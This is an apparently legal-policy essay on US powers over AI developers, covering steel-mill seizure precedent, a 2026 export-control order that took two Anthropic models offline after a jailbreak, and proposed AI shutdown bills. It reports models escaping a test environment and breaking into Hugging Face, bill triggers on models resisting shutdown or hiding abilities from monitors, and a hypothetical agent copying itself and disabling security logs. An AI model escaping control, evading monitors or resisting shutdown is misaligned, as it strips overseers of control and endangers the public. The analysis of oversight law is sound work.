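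### Seizure and the steel mills

A president who could not compel a company to cooperate might try to take it over. The leading case on such seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that a halt in production would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power.

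Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what has become the standard test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. The DPA then contained a power to take property, but the government considered its procedure too slow. Congress let that part of the Act lapse in 1953.

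A president who seized an AI developer today without a new statute would face a similar problem. One law still in force lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for military goods, but it covers articles and materials meant exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear-weapons programme. A general-purpose model with millions of civilian users does not fit that description well.

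*Youngstown* gives less protection against a president who stops buying a company's products. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop its products. This was the one claim it lost completely before Lin, who held that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to give that order. Its successful claims depended on why and how the government had acted.

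### Nationalisation and state shareholdings

Congress could authorise a takeover of an AI company. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a wartime statute, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. The government would also have to persuade staff not to resign.

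Buying a minority stake is cheaper and does not require a seizure. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. At the February valuation, a similar stake in Anthropic would have cost about $38 billion. The Intel stake gave officials little control, because it came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

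A golden share can provide more control for less money, because it gives its holder a veto over particular decisions. Trump obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker, and he can use the share to block plant closures or a headquarters move. A golden share in an AI developer could in theory let the government veto the release of a model or the sale of its weights. But the government could demand one only when the developer needed something from it, such as approval for a merger.

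Ownership also gives the government a financial interest in the company it is supposed to supervise. A state with a large stake in one developer would lose money if it delayed that developer's next model, and would gain if it delayed a rival's.

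## The June 2026 export-control order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials did not need a contract with the company or a stake in it to impose the controls. They withdrew them 18 days later.

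### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and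 Security, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a House committee asked in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter and disables both models within hours |
| 13 June | David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publishes the administration's account |
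| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House ask for the evidence and legal basis |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws all the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic could apply for licences through the department's ordinary online portal. The requirement would last until the department revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export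 Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Under the order, American citizens and permanent residents could have kept using both models. But many people use Claude through another company's software, and Anthropic sees that company's account, not the user's nationality. Continuing to serve foreigners by mistake would have risked heavy penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties apply to each violation, so they could add up quickly for a popular model that answers millions of prompts a day.

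### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once the company had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

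Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the letter. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, but argued that recalling products over narrow ones would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models.

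The company later repeated the Amazon test on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. It asked eight models to write the exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She seems to be the outside expert Anthropic brought in to assess the findings, so her opinion is not fully independent. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it.

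Part of the disagreement arises because attackers can use code that defenders write for security work. A defender writes a "proof of concept", a short program that triggers a flaw, to show that the flaw is real and to check that a patch works, and an attacker can start from the same program. Officials and engineers could therefore read the same output and disagree in good faith about how dangerous it was.

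The settlement suggests that Anthropic was closer to the truth about the jailbreak itself. The government let Fable 5 return after the company added a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. A fix that narrow should not have satisfied officials if the technique had unlocked everything Mythos can do.

Sacks had a better case about the company's conduct. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, and the company did not deny this in its statement of 12 June. The company built the new classifier in less than three weeks, so it could probably have offered to build it before the letter arrived.

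Semafor reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak. If true, the report would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because a jailbreak of Fable could give Mythos's approved users nothing they did not already have.

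### How an "is informed" letter works

American exporters normally learn whether they need a licence by finding their product on the Commerce Department's public list and looking up the destination. An "is informed" letter bypasses the list. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they do not have to approve a letter. The three departments did not formally review this letter.

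The department had used such letters mainly in the chip trade. In August 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China, and about six weeks later it issued a public rule. In May 2025 it sent letters to makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them in early July after a trade deal with China. Those companies were selling identifiable products to customers in a particular country, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered an online service and every foreign national in the world.

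Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** lets the department require a licence for any item under the export rules if there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use by certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

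To defend the order in court, the department would have to show that the export rules cover AI models and that giving a customer access to a model counts as exporting it. It would also have to justify restricting every foreign national and show that it had followed the required procedure.

### Is a model "technology"?

The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights fit this definition reasonably well. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled certain weights on this basis, though the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any item they were needed to develop, produce or use. The definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996 and cannot have been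 written with AI in mind.

Rozenshtein suggests treating dangerous answers as the controlled technology. Instructions for building a tool used in cyberattacks might be information needed to develop a controlled item, and the customer clearly receives such an answer. This is probably the government's best argument for controlling API access. But it supports a ban only on dangerous answers, not on harmless ones such as a lease summary for a Canadian user. To justify a complete ban, the department would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not mention individual answers either.

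### Does answering a prompt export the model?

The deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, as when a chip company shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas. The rule probably covers Anthropic's foreign staff, since its engineers can work directly with the weights, whereas customers receive only the model's answers.

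The department's earlier decisions make it hard to call those answers a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has to be revealed.

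Officials could argue that a model's answers count as a release because customers can use them to extract its abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares the answers to object code, the version of a program that computers run after it is translated from human-readable source code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. It would be odd if laborious copying turned a model's answers into a release when it does not do so for object code.

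The comparison is imperfect because companies have already distilled Claude through millions of exchanges. But distillation takes huge numbers of prompts, so even on this argument a single customer's question would release very little. The department could have targeted mass querying without cutting off everyone else.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible, while the essay finds it a strained fit. But Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which laws Lutnick had used. He already doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The later essay tested the government's case against the letter's actual wording, which made the case look weaker.

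In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, takes the government's side. Loveless argues that if officials believe foreigners can unlock a dangerous capability, they should stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible advice in an emergency, but it assumes that access is a deemed export, which is the main legal question.

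### Every foreigner, everywhere

The military-intelligence rule concerns the spy services of a few countries, yet the letter applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for requiring licences worldwide for that reason. The department could reply that a spy can open an account from any country under any name, though the same is true of almost every online service a spy might find useful.

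The department's procedure is also questionable. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), the four House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that § 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony shows that the department held no interagency review. If a court decided that the Act required one, the department would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule alone.

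The order was probably lawful in stopping Anthropic's foreign employees from handling the weights, but probably unlawful in stopping ordinary customers from asking the models questions. The restriction on employees may have been counterproductive. Rozenshtein warned that it could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### The exception for informational materials

The president might instead have used IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions. It covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners than export law does, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already use it to restrict some cloud services. But the law's Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

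It is unclear whether the exception would protect a chatbot. Claude's answers are mostly text, which resembles the material that Congress wanted to protect. But the Treasury's regulations limit the exception to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and Claude writes each answer after the customer asks. A developer could reply that the model itself already exists, though the customer never receives it.

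The Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment. The closest provision in the export rules is 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, which exempts software that its owner has made freely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. The defence seems weak, since Anthropic gave the public access to the model but kept the model itself on its own servers. Developers who publish their weights have a much better claim to the exemption. Export law may therefore give officials more power over a closed model than over an open one that any foreign government can download.

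### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It had good commercial reasons to avoid a second lawsuit against the government. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had recently filed for a stock-market listing. Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the listing.

Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued instead. It asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had used the model for only three days but said each further day without it was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Its main arguments were that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the department had exceeded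 its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials.

Legion's suit faced two obstacles. First, Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to prove something harder, such as that officials acted wholly outside their powers or violated the Constitution. Second, the department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that courts sometimes hear such cases when the defendant is free to repeat what it did, and Lutnick has expressly reserved the right to do so. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported.

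### A bill to control remote access

Congress was already considering whether to give the Commerce Department the power that Lutnick claimed. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American items over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). It reached the Senate the next day and had gone no further by June (Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The sponsors of a Senate version, a Republican and a Democrat, acknowledge that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

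Critics of the order see the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power. The evidence is useful but inconclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Even if the bill passed, it would cover remote access only to items already under export control, so the department would still have to establish that a particular model is one of them.

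In November the department did regulate remote access, but only to hardware. The new rule covers advanced chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Because the chips that go into the data centre are certainly exports, officials can control them without arguing that using a chip over the internet is also an export. They also published the rule and applied it to the whole industry.

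### The terms of release

The department restored access in two stages. On 26 June it exempted more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The export controls on Fable 5 remained. Officials released Mythos 5 first even though it had weaker safeguards, presumably because they could vet its users. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

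Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, relates the terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

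The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, a condition vague enough to cover almost anything. Anthropic now has something close to a conditional licence, although officials have never called it that. The conditions also cover models that did not exist when the company accepted them.

The company published more detailed promises of its own. It said it would give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and supply computing power for their research. It also said it would notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Much of this matches the voluntary framework the administration was still writing at the time.

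Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the company passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less helpful to defenders.

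One part of the settlement could prevent a similar dispute. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would score each one on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
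4. How easily can other people find it?

If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first two. Officials might have scored it differently, but they and Anthropic would at least have been arguing about the same questions. The scale is a draft by companies that sell or host these models, and the government has not promised to use it.

### Speed, evidence and equal treatment

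Anthropic removed both models on the day it received the letter, three days after launching them. The first approved organisations regained access after 14 days and the public after 19. An agency that can act without consulting anyone can also be slow to correct a mistake, because nobody else has the power to make it decide. The House members asked which criteria the department would use to restore access and who would make the decision. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

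The public evidence comes almost entirely from people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic published its tests of rival models, which other researchers could repeat if they had Amazon's report. The government published no technical assessment. When the House committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their view correctly, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

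Officials also treated Anthropic differently from its rivals. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways of deciding which models to control. Under an incremental-risk test, a government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Under a capability test, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, on the reasoning that it cannot recall an ability once it has spread. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report, neither test would have singled out Fable 5, because the first would have restricted neither model and the second would have restricted both.

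The government's best argument for treating Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5 is that Fable 5 had a much more dangerous model behind its safeguards. A small weakness in those safeguards might have led to a larger one, whereas a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could unlock only GPT-5.5's capabilities. This would be a reasonable argument, but Lutnick did not make it in the letter, and developers cannot plan around an unpublished standard.

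Without a published reason, it is also harder to rule out that the order was motivated by hostility towards Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Sacks denied that the disputes were connected. Hegseth undercut that denial by presenting the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His remark shows that a senior official welcomed the order, but not that Lutnick issued it to punish Anthropic. The quick settlement is evidence against that motive, since officials who wanted to punish the company did not have to let its models back online within three weeks.

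No second "is informed" letter to an AI developer has become public. These letters are confidential, so outsiders would learn of another only if the company or an official disclosed it, or if a popular model suddenly disappeared. The threat of another letter is still useful to officials. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in Trump's June order.

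## Emergency shutdown powers in statutes and bills

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules that Congress had written for other purposes to stop two Anthropic models. European Union law already lets officials take a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. American politicians are proposing emergency shutdown powers in two House bills, an outline for a third, a Senate draft and a set of recommendations in California, and Anthropic has drafted its own proposal. The proposals differ most in what officials must establish before they act and how soon a judge can overrule them.

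### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the models acted without human direction. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* names GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a model family whose release officials had delayed in June.

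Days later, on 23 July, House members introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as a reason. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the broader FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

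It is doubtful whether either bill would have let officials shut down the models over this incident. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models were in a test when they escaped. Officials could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but OpenAI could reply that the models were still working on a test task. The bill's text is dated 13 July, so its sponsors probably wrote it before they knew about the break-in.

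The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers apply only at the level of a catastrophe. To use them, officials would have had to find that the models threatened far more harm than they had already caused. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in August for the bill to include language on containing models.

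### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to products customers already have, for example by disabling them.

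The article lets the Commission act "where necessary and appropriate", a loose standard, although EU law also requires its measures to be proportionate. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model gives it a serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

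A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in an urgent case. The provider can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, which stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, but its known steps against OpenAI and Anthropic have been requests for information. Article 93 is also a power over products on the market, so it fits a chatbot on sale in Europe much better than an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory.

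### What the two House bills would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
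- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. The last is very broad, since models often do things their operators did not intend, but the secretary's response must be proportionate. The bill also directs the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would have to build and maintain the means to stop their models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, vetoed in 2024, would have required much the same before training began.

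The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a much higher threshold. Under the July text, the commerce secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

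The secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, after which the secretary can renew it by making new findings. In every order, the secretary must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, neither of which Lutnick did in his letter to Anthropic.

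The FRONTIER Act would cover more of what developers do than the AI Kill Switch Act. Its orders could stop training and internal use as well as public access, and they would apply to any company that has trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology, so it would not apply to a wealthy start-up with a dangerous unreleased model and no customers.

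The penalties also differ. For a model that brings in $20 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty of $10 million a day would be too small on its own to make the company obey. But executives who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The AI Kill Switch Act would take the whole $20 million a day but has no criminal penalty.

### Outlines, recommendations and a company's draft

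California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the governor-elect intends to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. A cap would need a measurable quantity, such as the computing power a company gives to AI-run research, and inspectors with access to the company's operations.

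A day later, three members of Congress from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they are still asking for advice on the text. The outline, described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws.

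Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would let officials block a model only after showing a judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. Critics complained that technology firms were dictating acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Their objection to the draft's threshold of 50 people applies equally to the FRONTIER Act and California's existing law, which use the same number. The court requirement is more distinctive, and it plainly benefits Anthropic, which has already lost two models to an order.

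| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Court review | Duration | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Its own evaluation, for risk-reduction measures | After | No fixed limit | Supply and use of a marketed model |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination, then written findings | After a final order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Training, internal use and public access |
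| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland security secretary | Determination that the incident has occurred | After | No fixed limit | Operation and public access; training not mentioned |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Dangerous frontier models |
| California recommendations | An emergency | Awaits legislation | Awaits legislation | Awaits legislation | Awaits legislation | The model; self-improvement above a cap |
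| Anthropic draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Proof of the risk | Before | As long as the court's order | The model that the court blocks |

None of the American proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An updated version of the FRONTIER Act appeared in November, with penalties for near misses and a federal floor for state laws. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

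### Acting first or proving the case first

Officials who can order a shutdown without first persuading a judge can stop a model before it does much damage, but a company may lose weeks of business because of a mistake. Requiring a judge's approval first will reduce mistakes but may delay the shutdown until it is too late.

A simple calculation shows when each approach makes sense. Suppose that a shutdown costs a company and its customers $30 million a day, and that a court needs three days to decide. If the danger is real, three days of delay would cause an expected $3 billion of harm. Acting first wrongly costs $90 million. Officials should act first if the probability *q* that the danger is real satisfies

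*q* × $3 billion > (1 − *q*) × $90 million

This holds whenever *q* is above about 3 per cent. But if no court can review a mistaken order for 45 days, and it stays in force that long, the mistake costs $1.35 billion and officials need to be at least 31 per cent sure. Fast review makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence. If the delay would cause only $100 million of harm, officials should wait for the court unless they are about 47 per cent sure, even with the three-day review.

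Some existing laws combine the two approaches. In an emergency, for example, the US attorney general can authorise wiretaps of suspected foreign agents but must apply to a special court within seven days. Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. Anthropic's court-first rule would cause little delay if judges could order AI shutdowns as quickly.

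Getting evidence is the harder problem, because the company holds most of it. A government that must prove its case on the first day needs a way to get that evidence quickly, such as a legal duty on the company to hand it over or inspectors already working there.

### One incident under two bills

Suppose a large developer sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks. At 6 a.m. on a Monday, the company finds that the agent has copied itself onto several electricity firms' systems and switched off their security logs, though nobody told it to. No one has been hurt. The company cuts off the affected customers but keeps the agent running for everyone else. One electricity firm tells the government that the agent could cut power to a region with dozens of hospitals.

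The table follows the fastest plausible response by officials. Hours run from the discovery.

| Hour | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company has 15 days to report the incident | Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident |
| 4 | CISA hears from the electricity firm and consults the other agencies | The commerce secretary starts to assess the likely deaths and damage |
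| 8 | The homeland security secretary orders the company to suspend the agent | The secretary gives the company four hours to fix the problem |
| 9 | The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review | The company argues that it has contained the danger |
| 12 | The company has stopped the agent and notifies users | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
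| 24 | The order continues | The company asks the Commerce Department for a hearing |
| 56 | Last chance to ask the department to reconsider | The order continues |
| 84 | The order continues | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 176 | The department must answer by now, and silence means no | The order continues |
| 744 (day 31) | The order continues | The secretary must decide the company's appeal by now |
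| 912 (day 38) | The order continues until officials or a court end it | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one |

The AI Kill Switch Act is easier for officials to use on the first day, because they only have to decide that the agent escaped control. Under the FRONTIER Act, they also have to judge whether it could seriously harm more than 50 people. That is plausible because hospitals have lost power, but the secretary could hesitate.

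A company can challenge an order in court much sooner under the AI Kill Switch Act than under the FRONTIER Act, although judges may want it to ask the department to reconsider before they suspend the order. The FRONTIER Act bars most lawsuits until the secretary issues a final order. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company may never get a ruling on whether the provisional order was lawful. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have imposed the same controls without any ordinary court review.

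The FRONTIER Act also gives the secretary an incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments. A final order must include an assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so without them the secretary has less to prove.

### What existing emergency laws could reach

Without a new statute, a president would have to interpret an existing one broadly to order a shutdown. IEEPA, the sanctions law, requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. A foreign intelligence service that had gained access to a model would meet that requirement, but a model that broke out of a Californian data centre by itself would not.

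IEEPA is also limited to transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president could use it to cut off a developer's customers abroad, subject to the exception for informational materials. The government might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders give it power over the whole company, but a court would probably want clearer authority before letting the government stop service to Americans.

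Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government close or take control of "any facility or station for wire communication" if the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. In 2010, this wording came up in a debate over whether the president already had an internet kill switch. It fits a data centre's fibre-optic connections much better than the processors inside, so an order could cut off public access to an AI system but might not stop training or internal use.

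The law has a broader provision for radio, which the president can use in any national emergency. That provision would be a poor basis for closing a data centre just because its equipment gives off radio waves. Both laws are weakest against a model that causes harm by accident in peacetime, which the new bills are meant to cover.

### Due process and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give a company due process before taking its property, which usually means notice and a hearing. Courts allow officials to act first in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing. In 1981 it upheld a law that lets inspectors halt dangerous surface mining immediately, noting that the operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days.

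Both House bills would probably survive a general challenge on this ground. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for a hearing and decision, which is well within what courts have tolerated. In 1988 the Supreme Court accepted up to 90 days between an indicted bank official's suspension and a decision on that suspension. But a grand jury had already found grounds to charge the official, whereas nobody outside the government would have reviewed the grounds for a provisional order.

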